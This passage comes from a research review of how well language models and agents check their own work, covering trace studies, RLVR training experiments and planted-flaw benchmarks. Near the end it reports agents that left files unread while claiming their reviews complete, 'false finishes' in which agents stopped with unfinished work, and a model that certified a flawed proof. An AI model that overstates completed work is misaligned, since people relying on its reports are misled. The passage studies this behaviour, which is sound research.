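A low score isn't always a fault. In one decorative check that the researchers print, the original starts from sec x / sin x = 1/(cos x sin x), and the altered version has a 4 in place of the 1. A model that keeps its answer after this change has ignored a line that makes no sense. It is more worrying when the earlier steps contain errors, the check is correct, and the model still gives the wrong answer. The researchers tried to make models use such checks through steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations at the words of the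 check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. In those cases, the trace already contained the information needed for a correction, but the model had not used it. Zhao and colleagues describe the method as approximate and designed it mainly for mathematics.

### Choosing among finished solutions

A model can also use its judgement to choose among several of its own solutions. Jain (2026), in *The Self-Verification Cliff*, had models attempt 86 AIME problems eight times each and pick the answer they trusted most. GPT-5.4-mini found the right answer at least once on 47 problems (54.7%) but picked it on only 36 (41.9%), so it chose a wrong answer on 11 problems where it had found the right one. Jain calculates that self-selection captured 36% of the improvement a perfect judge could have made for GPT-5.4-mini, and 43% for Gemini-3.5-flash. Taking the most common of the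 eight answers didn't eliminate these selection errors either.

Jain also reports that the stronger of the two models had the larger gap and concludes that the gap widens with ability, but two models are too few to establish a trend. Letting a stronger model from the other family make the choice raised the score by 3.5 points, and letting a weaker one make it lowered the score by 2.3, which on 86 problems are differences of three problems and two problems. The main gap is large enough to take seriously, and it matters for research because an agent that analyses its data in eight ways has to make a similar choice about which result to report.

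### Agents that can run their work

In the studies discussed so far, the models could check their work only by writing more text. A terminal agent, which works through a computer's command line, can run its solution and see what happens. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, tested ten such agents on TerminalBench2.1, a set of 89 tasks, each with an official test that decides whether the agent succeeded.

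The researchers used language models to find the point in the logs where an agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the environment and ran the official test to see whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it. They compared that test result with the outcome of the agent's own check and with the final result to measure separately how often agents started a check, detected an error and repaired it.

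The agents started a check in 99.53% of cases, although Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it in a loop, may have influenced this. The checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions, and the agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, but when it reported none, the solution was right only 51.52% of the time.

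The last figure depends heavily on how often the first solution was right. The averages imply that this was the case about 31% of the time, so 100 first solutions would divide roughly like this:

| First solution | Check finds no error | Check finds an error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 3 | 31 |
| Wrong | 27 | 42 | 69 |
| All | 55 | 45 | 100 |

A passed check modestly raises the chance that a solution is right, from 31% to about 51%. If 80 of the 100 first solutions had been right, a solution that passed the same checks would have had about a 90% chance of being right. In an open-ended experiment, nobody knows how likely a result is to be right before it is checked, so the reliability of a result that passes is uncertain even when the check's detection rate is known.

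The 61% combines two abilities that matter separately for experiments. An agent may miss an error because it ran a test that could not have exposed the error or because it misread the output of a good test. The agents differed more in repairing errors than in detecting them, with repair rates ranging from 23.65% to 75.68%. Repair rates also correlated almost perfectly with final scores (0.98), partly because every repaired error counts towards the final score.

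Work after the first complete solution raised the terminal agents' success rate by an average of 25.4 points, compared with 1.4 to 3.5 points in Kang and colleagues' measurements in mathematics. The terminal agents probably had more errors left to fix, and they were different models working on different tasks. Still, running a program can give an agent information that its reasoning didn't contain, such as an error message or the fact that a file is missing.

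Even so, agents miss problems when the tests they can see are too easy. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, including reproductions of experiments, with partial credit from 0 to 1. The visible tests for the data-processing and engineering tasks cover little more than file formats and a few simple examples. Hidden tests add harder inputs, such as missing values, renamed fields or rotated images, so an agent can pass every visible test and still have a faulty solution.

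The researchers call a run a "false finish" if the agent stops by its own choice with a score of at least 0.75 but hasn't passed. They counted 14 among the 124 runs that agents ended early, and they conclude that current agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is. The evidence that this is systematic is thin, because half of the cases may come from a single misleading task. Seven models stopped too soon on that task, scoring between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. Running out of time was much more common and accounted for 79% of the unresolved runs.

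### Current frontier systems

Probing and step perturbation require access to a model's activations or its full reasoning, so researchers have mostly applied them to models with public weights. Chen and colleagues likewise concentrated on open models because they needed unaltered traces. Much of the evidence therefore comes from DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, and from models of a few billion parameters. The strongest closed systems may check their work better, or in ways that their published output doesn't reveal.

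The few results on newer open models are mixed. Chen and colleagues found more effective self-monitoring in MiniMax-M2 than in DeepSeek-R1, while Zhao and colleagues still classed about a third of Kimi-K2.6's steps as decorative. These findings are compatible because a model can write many unnecessary steps and still catch more of its errors.

Better models also make some older measures less useful. If a model gets 98 of 100 problems right on the first attempt, nearly all of its reflections will be confirmatory, however good its checks are. For such a model, researchers need to use problems hard enough to produce errors and report both the share of errors it catches and repairs and the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. The replay method that Luo and colleagues used can measure both shares in a closed system, since it requires only the agent's commands and an official test.

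The results on hard questions don't guarantee that reasoning about experiments will be genuine, even though experiments are hard, because difficulty depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that, within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model settled on its answers earlier than smaller ones did on the same questions. A question that made DeepSeek-R1 think may be routine for a newer system. A flawed experiment can also look easy if its result is close to what the agent expected, and in these studies further reasoning was least likely to change anything when the model was confident.

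## Training experiments that test beyond the trained domain

Training experiments measure how training changes a model, whereas trace studies mostly describe a finished one. Researchers test a model on one kind of problem before and after training it on another, and attribute any difference in results to the training. Most of these experiments count correct answers in the new domain. Few measure whether the model can find errors there, which matters more for checking experimental work.

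### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Mathematics RLVR differs from ordinary chat training in both the prompts and the reward, so comparing the two kinds of training can't show which difference matters. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, varied the prompts and the reward separately. They started each run from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same algorithm, with 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects with known answers, or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a checker or from a reward model, which learns from human preferences to score a whole response. The reward model never saw a reference answer.

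The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and the length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges how often a response beats a reference response.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 |
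| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Chat training produced almost all of the gain in mathematics without checking answers. The share of MATH500 problems with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, so the gain was not just from tidier formatting. A run with only about 1,000 chat prompts reached 76.4. Mathematics RLVR, which checks answers, did slightly better on the harder AIME problems, scoring 14.3 compared with 11.7 for chat training.

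Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may capture some of what makes an answer correct. The base model may also have already had most of the ability, which many kinds of training could bring out. In either case, a higher mathematics score after RLVR is weak evidence that the model learned anything special from the checker, such as a habit of checking.

Mathematics RLVR improved the chat responses, but much less than chat training did. Training on more checked problems doesn't seem to close the gap. General-Reasoner-4B, which another group trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. The gap also appeared in an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.6 after mathematics RLVR and 63.6 after chat training. It remained when Yin and colleagues used a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored everything lower. Some of the gap is unsurprising,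 because a reward model trained on preferences rewards roughly the same qualities as a preference judge.

Neither column measures checking, and a judge of chat responses may well prefer a confident report of a leaky experiment to a careful report. The set-up also leaves out much of what matters for research agents, since the models used no tools and gave single answers of limited length with extended thinking turned off. Most of the checks in the trace studies occurred in the kind of long reasoning that this mode omits.

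### Right answers in other domains

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, used GRPO to train the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding only correct final answers. For mathematics, they trained on 10,000 DeepScaleR problems, 10,000 CountDown puzzles, or both.

DeepScaleR training raised the base model's average on logic puzzles from 9.07 to 24.08 and lowered its average on programming from 67.46 to 60.60. The instruct version changed in the same directions, from 20.82 to 27.33 on puzzles and from 72.87 to 65.82 on programming. CountDown training raised the base model's CountDown score from 1.05 to 76.61 but lowered its programming average much further, to 29.59. Lee and colleagues showed that models learn to check their attempts at this puzzle, so the drop suggests that a model can master a task built around checking without becoming more careful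 on other tasks.

The averages hide some odd results. After DeepScaleR training, the base model's score rose from 70.12 to 82.00 on one programming test, HumanEval, but fell from 64.80 to 39.20 on another, MBPP. Both tests ask for short Python programs, so a change in how the model formats its answers is a more likely cause of the drop than a loss of programming ability. Li and colleagues found that a mismatch between the training and test prompts severely lowers scores, and they attributed many of the base model's losses after training on code to inconsistent formatting.

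Formatting may explain some of the gains too. On the logic puzzle set Zebra, the base model scored 0.27 before training, 21.46 after mathematics training and 31.24 after code training. The instruct version fell from 31.50 to 29.66 after mathematics training. All of its gain on puzzles came from a second set, Knights and Knaves, whose characters either always lie or always tell the truth.

Yin and colleagues found the opposite effect on programming. Mathematics RLVR raised their 4-billion-parameter model from 58.5 to 82.9 on HumanEval and from 44.1 to 61.1 on MBPP. The two studies used different base models and test prompts, and either difference could have reversed the result. A claim that mathematics training helps or hurts another skill should therefore include the model's name and the exact test.

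In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 problem generators, each with its own checker. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problems and tested it on others. Training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy in algebra from 23.83% to 52.89% and in geometry from 0.83% to 23.17%. Training on algebra lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of puzzles about patterns in grids, from 6.49% to 4.18%.

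The model trained on games stayed poor at them but gained 21.8 points in algebra, so it could probably already do a good deal of algebra before the training. Gains also depend on the starting model. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on their mathematics tasks and tested them on MATH, an outside benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gained 9.7 points and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained 1.1, with a standard error of about 0.7 on each score. Most of the training experiments here use Qwen models, so the large gains may not be typical.

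### Accuracy and error detection

All of these results concern transferred accuracy, meaning that training in one domain leads to more right answers in another. Transferred error detection would mean that the training also makes a model better at telling sound work from faulty work in the other domain. Accuracy can improve without any improvement in error detection. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right on its first attempt and detects 10 of its 40 errors. After training, it gets 80 right and detects 5 of its 20 errors. It makes half as many errors but still detects only a quarter of them. An agent that improved only in this way would make fewer mistakes when running experiments but would be no better at detecting flaws in them.

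To measure how well a model detects flaws, researchers need to test it on both flawed and sound work, because a model can catch more flaws by rejecting more work overall. In another invented example, a model judges 100 flawed and 100 sound experiments. Before training, it rejects 30 of the flawed ones and 10 of the sound ones. After training, it rejects 45 flawed and 25 sound. It catches 15 more flawed experiments but wrongly rejects 15 more sound ones, so the number of correct verdicts stays at 120 (30 + 90 before training, 45 + 75 after).

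### One set of solutions, judged before and after

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, came closest to measuring what RLVR does to error detection. They trained three instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with GRPO for 1,000 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy of each model for right answers and another only for correctly judging whether its own answers were right, on batches with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They then had the original and both trained copies judge solutions that a small version of DeepSeek-R1 had written for mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

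| Model size | Before this training | Rewarded for right answers | Rewarded for right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58 | 45.95 | 62.31 |
| 3 billion | 59.82 | 55.19 | 65.69 |
| 7 billion | 64.46 | 68.84 | 69.50 |

Every copy judged solutions from the same outside source, so a change in its score can't come from a change in its own answers. Training with rewards for right answers barely improved the smallest model's judgement and made the middle-sized model's worse. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't bring a corresponding improvement in checking, much as Shao and colleagues argued about proofs.

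The largest model fits that conclusion less well, because its verdicts improved nearly as much with answer rewards (4.38 points) as with verdict rewards (5.04 points). Perhaps a model has to be good enough at a subject before practice in solving problems also improves its judgement. Three models from one family aren't enough to establish that, but the possibility matters because current frontier models are far more capable than any of these.

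Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from an error partway through a solution. For 1,545 problems, they had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps of a solution to include mistakes, then asked the models to continue. The copy trained on verdicts reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the copy trained on answers did only slightly better. This test is closer to what a researcher needs than asking for a verdict, since nobody tells the model that something is wrong, but it doesn't measure error detection separately from repair.

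Training on verdicts also improved the models' own answers. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the copies trained only to judge scored about as well as those trained to solve, with 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. The largest model's judge-trained copy also used about a quarter as many tokens as its solve-trained copy. Skill seems to transfer more easily from judging to solving than the reverse, at least within mathematics, and most RLVR trains models to solve.

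### Judging across four domains

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) extends the measurement beyond mathematics. The researchers first trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate 14 million examples. They then used GRPO to train a separate copy for 400 steps on each of five domains: mathematics, code, science, instruction following, and agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over several turns. They trained another copy on all five domains for 1,000 steps.

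Every copy then judged its own solutions to problems in mathematics, code, science and instruction following. It saw only the final answer in one condition and the full reasoning in the other. The science questions came from GPQA-Diamond, which Boppana and colleagues also used.

The next table covers these science questions, assuming that the published judge score is the percentage of correct verdicts. The third column is a calculated baseline, the score a copy would get by calling all of its answers right or all of them wrong, whichever scores higher.

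| Reinforcement learning on | Own answers right | Same verdict every time | Verdicts right, with full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 42.7 | 57.3 | 73.4 |
| Mathematics | 58.5 | 58.5 | 56.2 |
| Code | 46.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| Science | 53.8 | 53.8 | 78.5 |
| Agent tasks | 46.1 | 53.9 | 81.1 |
| All five | 53.6 | 53.6 | 42.6 |

Training on mathematics improved the model's science answers more than training on science did, but it made the model worse at detecting errors. Its share of correct verdicts fell from 73.4% to 56.2%, slightly below what it would have scored by approving everything.

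A weakness of that comparison, which Chen and colleagues avoided, is that each copy judged its own answers, so the copies judged different material. The mathematics copy made fewer errors, and the ones that remained may have been harder to spot. When the mathematics copy saw only its final answers, its verdicts improved from 48.3% to 60.9%, barely better than approving every answer.

Agent training gave the opposite result. Verdicts based on the full reasoning improved in all four domains, from 91.8% to 95.3% in mathematics, 95.7% to 99.4% in code, 72.3% to 88.5% in instruction following and 73.4% to 81.1% in science. This comparison is somewhat safer because agent training changed the copy's accuracy on the mathematics, science and instruction problems by less than four points, so the answers it judged were probably about as hard to judge as before. The researchers think agent tasks force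 a model to evaluate the result of each tool call, and that this carries over to reading a chain of reasoning. They didn't test that explanation, but the gains are the best evidence in these experiments that error detection can transfer, and they came from the kind of training most like research.

The copy trained on all five domains did worst. Its verdicts based on the full reasoning averaged 58.1% across the four domains, compared with 83.3% before reinforcement learning. On instruction following they fell to 27.5%, even though the copy followed its instructions about 94% of the time. Since only about 6% of the responses were faulty, the copy must have rejected many good ones or failed to give a usable verdict. The low score therefore probably reflects a breakdown in judging more than missed errors. The researchers say that on such tasks a judge tends to approve a good plan that the response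 then fails to carry out, but that can't be the main cause here because so few responses were faulty.

According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed domains during reinforcement learning, while others trained separate models and combined them. Combining the weights of the five separate copies kept the average at 82.3%, so RLVR in many domains doesn't inevitably cause the damage. The evidence of damage also comes from a single 4-billion-parameter model, and larger models may not suffer from it.

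### Training models to criticise

If rewards for answers don't reliably teach error detection, developers can reward detection directly, as long as they have a way to check the model's verdicts. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this with code in *Critique-Coder*. They trained Qwen3-4B in thinking mode with GRPO on about 23,000 programming problems. For most problems, the reward was the share of tests that the model's program passed. For 20% of them, the model instead received a program written by another model and earned a reward of 1 for correctly judging whether it worked.

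The researchers then tested the model on four sets of logic problems from the benchmark BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The original model averaged 46.7%, a version trained only to write programs averaged 48.8%, and the version with critique training averaged 52.8%. The critique version did best on all four sets, which range from calculations with dates and times to ambiguous pronouns. Both trained versions used the same pool of problems, so its advantage can't come from extra data.

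The test counted the logic problems the model solved, not the errors it found in someone else's logic. Ruan and colleagues believe that critique training makes a model reflect more while it works. The trained model did write longer reasoning on programming problems, and longer reasoning could raise a logic score even if the model were no better at detecting errors. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, however, training on verdicts made the reasoning much shorter, so the two methods may improve answers in different ways.

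A second test bears more directly on checking. Ruan and colleagues had the trained 4-billion-parameter model write ten programs for each problem, criticise each program 64 times, and choose the one with the most favourable verdicts. This brought no improvement, even though the model had been trained to judge finished programs in the same domain. It saw only the problem and the program, without the reasoning behind it, and couldn't run anything. An agent with a terminal would have more evidence, but one that rereads its own finished analysis has much the same task.

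In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used separate models for solving and judging. The actor solves a problem, the critic judges the solution and comments on it, and the actor then revises it. At first the researchers rewarded the critic according to whether the revision was right. Some versions of this reward made the critic too cautious, and it left wrong answers alone. Another made it too eager, and its comments led the actor to change right answers to wrong ones. In each case, the critic got better at judging one kind of solution, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other, as in the invented example of the more suspicious model.

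Their solution was to train in two stages. The first rewards only a correct verdict. The second uses

reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the verdict is right)

plus a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that came out of the first stage. They trained critics based on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems. On new problems from MATH, one of those sets, the 7-billion-parameter critic's verdicts were right 85.20% of the time. The same critic before reinforcement learning managed 67.59%, and the better of two earlier methods that rewarded only the revision reached 71.42%.

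Xi and colleagues took problems outside the training sets from SVAMP, a collection of arithmetic word problems, and TheoremQA, whose questions require theorems. The table shows the actor's accuracy with the larger models.

| Test | No critic | Critic before reinforcement learning | Critic after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 80.3 | 83.0 | 89.7 |
| TheoremQA | 19.4 | 20.5 | 21.4 |

The critic helped on both sets, but on TheoremQA reinforcement learning contributed only 0.9 points. The table reports the actor's accuracy after revision, not the critic's verdicts, so it can't show whether the critic detects more errors or explains them better. "Out of domain" here means a different collection of mathematics problems, some easier than those in training.

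### The missing comparison

Apart from the chat benchmarks, the main tests in these studies, even those furthest from the training data, use problems with answer keys. Any test needs a key for scoring, but these tests are limited because a model judging a solution can solve the problem again from the question and compare the results. An agent checking the leaky image classifier can't do that, because the right accuracy can't be worked out from the task description.

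Xi and colleagues also ran experiments on news summaries, which rule-based checkers cannot mark. This is closer to open-ended work, but a model can still check a summary against the original article. Experimental work often has no such source to check against, because the evidence of a flaw may not exist until someone runs another test.

None of these studies tests the same model on flawed experiments both before and after RLVR, which is the comparison most needed to determine whether verification transfers. Comparing a reasoning model with another company's chat model can't replace that test, because the two also differ in size, pre-training data and every other stage of training.

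The designs above contain most of what such a study would need. Chen and colleagues had the original and trained versions judge solutions from the same source, and a study of experimental work could do the same with reports, code and data, some sound and some flawed. It should count false alarms as well as detections. It should also record whether the model looks for problems unprompted, because the model was asked to judge in every direct measurement of verdicts above.

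The study would also need a control, because Yin and colleagues found that chat training raised mathematics scores almost as much as mathematics RLVR did. An improvement in finding flaws after RLVR might therefore come from reinforcement learning in general. A third copy, trained on chat with a reward model, would help test this. If it found as many leaks and confounds as the RLVR copy, with no more false alarms, there would be no reason to attribute the improvement to the checker in particular. Training at this scale would take little compute, since each of Yin and colleagues' runs took about 20 to 27 GPU-hours. Building a good set of flawed experiments would probably take more work.

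## Tests with planted flaws in experiments and papers

To test whether models can recognise flaws in experiments, researchers can plant an error in published research or working code and see whether a model finds it. Because they know where the error is, they can score the model without knowing the right result of the experiment. In all of these tests, however, the researchers ask the model to review or debug the work, so the tests don't measure whether it would look for flaws on its own.

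An earlier test, SPOT, used 91 real errors from 83 published papers with corrections or retractions (Son, Hong and colleagues, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, 2025). The best model scored about 21%. Real errors are hard to collect, and a paper with one known error may contain others, so if a model flags a different error, it could be a false alarm or a real error that hadn't been recorded. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead inserted errors that invalidate a paper's claims and asked models to identify and locate them, but it didn't measure false alarms on clean papers.

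### Choosing the sounder of two designs

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to judging an experiment. The researchers started with 981 machine learning papers that three leading conferences had selected for talks or special mention. A language model rewrote experiments from these papers as proposals of about 1,050 words, then planned one flaw for each proposal and edited the text to include it, typically changing about 2% of the words. Further model calls rejected a pair of original and flawed proposals if the edit made no difference to the experiment, if detecting the flaw required the original paper, or if the wording gave the flaw away. The researchers also removed pairs that were easy for several models, which left 1,858 pairs.

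Confounded comparisons make up 20.5% of the flaws. Other flawed designs give one method more tuning than its rival, use a metric that doesn't match the claim, or break an assumption of a theorem the experiment relies on. Leakage, the flaw in the image-classifier example, accounts for only 2.8%, or about 52 pairs, so the overall scores are weak evidence of how well models detect it.

The model received the hypothesis, the research question and the two designs, and had to choose the more methodologically sound design. It compared each pair twice, with the order of the designs reversed the second time. Random guessing would get 50% of single comparisons right, but both comparisons right for only 25% of pairs. Always choosing the first design would also get 50% of single comparisons right, but never both for the same pair.

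Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both orders for 77.9% of the pairs. Claude Fable 5 did so for 79.6% of the pairs it answered, but declined to answer 7.8% of the set. Three somewhat older models, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged about 69%, based on the published counts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43%, although it got about 66% of the single comparisons right. Stronger models generally beat weaker ones on every type of flaw, but the pattern was less clear among the best models.

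Some of the remaining errors may be due to invalid pairs in the benchmark. The researchers had 92 people with graduate training in machine learning review 210 pairs, one person per pair. After learning what the planted flaw was, the reviewers accepted it as real and consequential in 166 cases. After correcting for the sample's overrepresentation of difficult pairs, Ebadian and colleagues estimate that 86% of the benchmark is valid. A perfect judge could therefore score anywhere from 86% to 100%. Before they learned which design was flawed, the reviewers preferred the original in only 123 of the 210 pairs. Because of how the researchers chose the sample, this isn't a fair measure of human ability, but it suggests that many of these flaws are hard for trained people too.

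An agent checking a new experiment rarely has a sound version to compare it with. The researchers therefore took 1,000 of the pairs and asked models to score each design separately from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as correct if the original had the higher average score. Every model did 4 to 19 percentage points worse than it had with the designs side by side. Opus 5 was again the best, with 68.8% of pairs correct, where chance is 50%.

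Even that figure may overstate how often a model would flag a flawed design. If the model gives the original 86 and the flawed version 85, the pair counts as correct, although both scores fall in the scoring guide's "sound" range. Neither version of the test yields a false-alarm rate, because both measure only which design of a pair the model prefers.

Every model tested became more accurate as the researchers raised its reasoning effort setting, though with diminishing returns. The quality of the model mattered more, since Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most other models at their best. The experiment varied how long finished models reasoned but didn't test them with reasoning switched off or before RLVR, so it can't show whether RLVR taught them to judge experiments.

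### Noticing a flaw and choosing it anyway

For 871 pairs, Opus 4.6 chose correctly in only one of the two orders. When models were inconsistent in this way, they usually chose correctly when the original design came first. To see whether the correct choices were lucky guesses, Ebadian and colleagues had Opus 4.7 compare the reasoning behind each one with a description of the planted flaw. In 801 of the 871 cases, Opus 4.6 had identified the altered detail and correctly explained why it was a problem, yet it chose the flawed design when the order changed. Across 19 models, the share of such correct choices with the right explanation was 85.5%. Two other judge models mostly agreed with Opus 4.7's labels.

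The reasoning behind the wrong choices shows how this can happen. One flawed design left failed cases out of a win rate. A model called this a red flag when the original design came first, but praised the same decision when the original came second. Another model identified a minor leak but chose the design with the leak because that design disclosed it, while the other didn't specify its procedure. Models also treated common practice as proof that a design was sound, or repeated the flawed design's justification.

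These models had the relevant concept but gave it too little weight. Of the four steps, the check fails between recognising the flaw and changing the verdict. Similarly, ProReviewer, an automated paper reviewer, identified some errors in its log but left them out of its review. Counting the flaws a model mentions while working would therefore overstate how many it catches.

### Errors in whole papers

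A reviewer of a full paper also has to find where the errors are. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 recent preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning and had a language model insert errors, which had to pass automatic validity checks. Each paper had one clean copy and three altered ones. Each altered copy normally contained four errors, one each in mathematics, numbers, citations and general consistency. This gave 177 errors in astrophysics and 180 in machine learning.

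Each error was subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error might be a small difference between the abstract and the main text, a clear one might swap two digits, and a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. In the general category, errors ranged from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the paper.

The researchers tested several models with two prompts, a single sentence asking for a referee report and 978 lines of instructions. They also tested Claude Code, which gave Opus 4.7 tools for running code and fetching papers, and their own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies with required checks. The table shows the percentage of planted errors each model or system found.

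| Reviewer | Instructions | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | One sentence | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One sentence | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 53.3 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | One sentence | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Detailed | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| Claude Code | One sentence | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Code | Detailed | 61.0 | 73.3 |
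| Skepthical | Its own | 70.6 | 76.7 |

A reviewer is unlikely to find a particular error by guessing, so there is no useful chance level for comparison. Skepthical and the detailed versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Code found 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Two small models that other groups had trained specifically to review papers found under 3% of all errors.

If checking skills did not transfer beyond mathematics and code, models should find mathematical and numerical errors much more easily than general ones. With detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 75.6% of the mathematical errors in astrophysics, 79.5% of the numerical ones and 72.7% of the general ones. Opus 4.7 with the one-sentence prompt found a smaller share of mathematical errors (32.5%) than of general ones (48.8%). Neither result fits the prediction well, but Zubeldia and colleagues warn that errors of different types may not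 be equally difficult even when they share a grade such as "subtle".

The false-alarm rate is the share of a reviewer's complaints about the clean copies that were clearly wrong. In astrophysics, it was below 9% for every system except the two small review models. In machine learning, it was below 10% for most systems, but between 11.5% and 22.7% for the single models with detailed instructions. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Among the frontier systems, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

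That last result is surprising for models with so much training in mathematics, but the researchers used Skepthical's own mathematics module to determine which of these complaints were false, so a mistake in that module could count against every other reviewer. They also used language models to determine whether a review had found each planted error, and compared those decisions with a person's on only one paper.

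The audit's best detection rates are far above SPOT's 21%, and its models are much newer. But part of the difference may come from the errors. SPOT's errors had survived publication, whereas a model wrote the audit's, which included typos and impossible percentages. The audit also didn't cover missing controls or whether an experiment was adequate for its claim, the kind of judgement that *Tampered ML* tests. It shows that current models can find many local errors in a paper, but not how much better they have become at finding errors like SPOT's.

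### Bugs in code that the agent can run

In *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent can inspect and run the project's code, whereas a paper's reviewers have only the authors' account of the work. The researchers built 22 machine learning projects based on Kaggle competitions, public contests in which people submit predictions for scoring. Another agent inserted bugs into the data loading, training and evaluation code. The researchers accepted its changes only if the program crashed or its score fell well beyond normal variation. They also applied the bugs one at a time to the clean code to find out which ones caused the crash or lower score.

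The tested agent had to repair the project and was given the score that the clean version should reach. A full repair had to recover at least 99% of that score and keep the affected parts of the code in use. A language model with the list of verified bugs also had to confirm that the agent had properly fixed each one. An agent that changed nothing would score zero. The test doesn't count false alarms directly, so it penalizes an unnecessary edit only if the edit does harm.

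| Bugs in the project | Fully repaired by Claude Opus 5.5 | Fully repaired by Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% | 90.9% |
| 5 | 31.8% | 27.3% |
| 10 | 13.6% | 31.8% |
| 23 to 60 | 9.1% | 0.0% |

Some of this decline is inevitable, because a full repair requires fixing every bug. If Opus 5.5 fixed each of ten bugs independently at its single-bug rate of 95.5%, it would fully repair about 63% of the projects (0.955¹⁰). It fully repaired 13.6%, which under the same independence assumption would correspond to fixing about 82% of the bugs. Each level has only 22 projects, so 13.6% is three projects, and small differences between the models mean little.

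A researcher who checked only the score could also miss remaining bugs. In a larger test on other projects, with changes in ten places, 69% of Claude Opus 5's runs restored the clean score, but only 53% also fixed the verified bugs.

Wu and colleagues also distinguish visible bugs, which lower the validation score that the agent sees, from silent ones, which damage only the final test predictions. In one case, an off-by-one error in the labels left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. All ten models they examined bug by bug fixed silent bugs much less often than visible ones. We would expect this if agents rely on the validation score to check their work. But silent bugs may differ in other ways, such as their location in the code, so the lack of a drop in the validation score may not explain the whole gap.

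The bugs a language model rated most realistic were the hardest to fix. Many were plausible but poor modelling choices, such as discarding too many negative examples, and often came with a comment justifying them. Justifications sometimes misled the models in *Tampered ML* in a similar way.

*BuggyMLE* also compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers first trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B to imitate successful repairs, then used GRPO on 40 projects that didn't overlap with the test. Reinforcement learning raised its rate of full repair from 50.0% to 72.7% on projects with one bug and from zero to 18.2% on projects with ten. A model can therefore learn from rewards to find faults in unfamiliar machine learning code. But the training task was itself bug repair, and the rewards relied on known clean scores and lists of bugs, so the result doesn't show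 that training on mathematics would teach the same skill.

### Recognition substituting for verification

An agent may not carry out a full review even when a user asks for one. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), 12 models reviewed collections of files, such as a billing service's code or 240 mathematical proofs. Each collection contained one to four planted defects. The researchers validated each defect by checking that a model reported it when shown only the relevant files and stopped reporting it after they repaired it. The main test counted missed defects but not false alarms.

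The agents left at least one file completely unread in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those runs the agent claimed its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had appeared in their context, compared with 1.8% when some or all of the evidence was missing. They therefore missed many of the defects because they chose not to read enough to recognize them.

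The remaining cases are more puzzling because the agent had the evidence and still didn't report the defect. To examine this, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a defective proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In some runs, the model certified the proof, and its report contained the correct form of the faulty step without mentioning the change.

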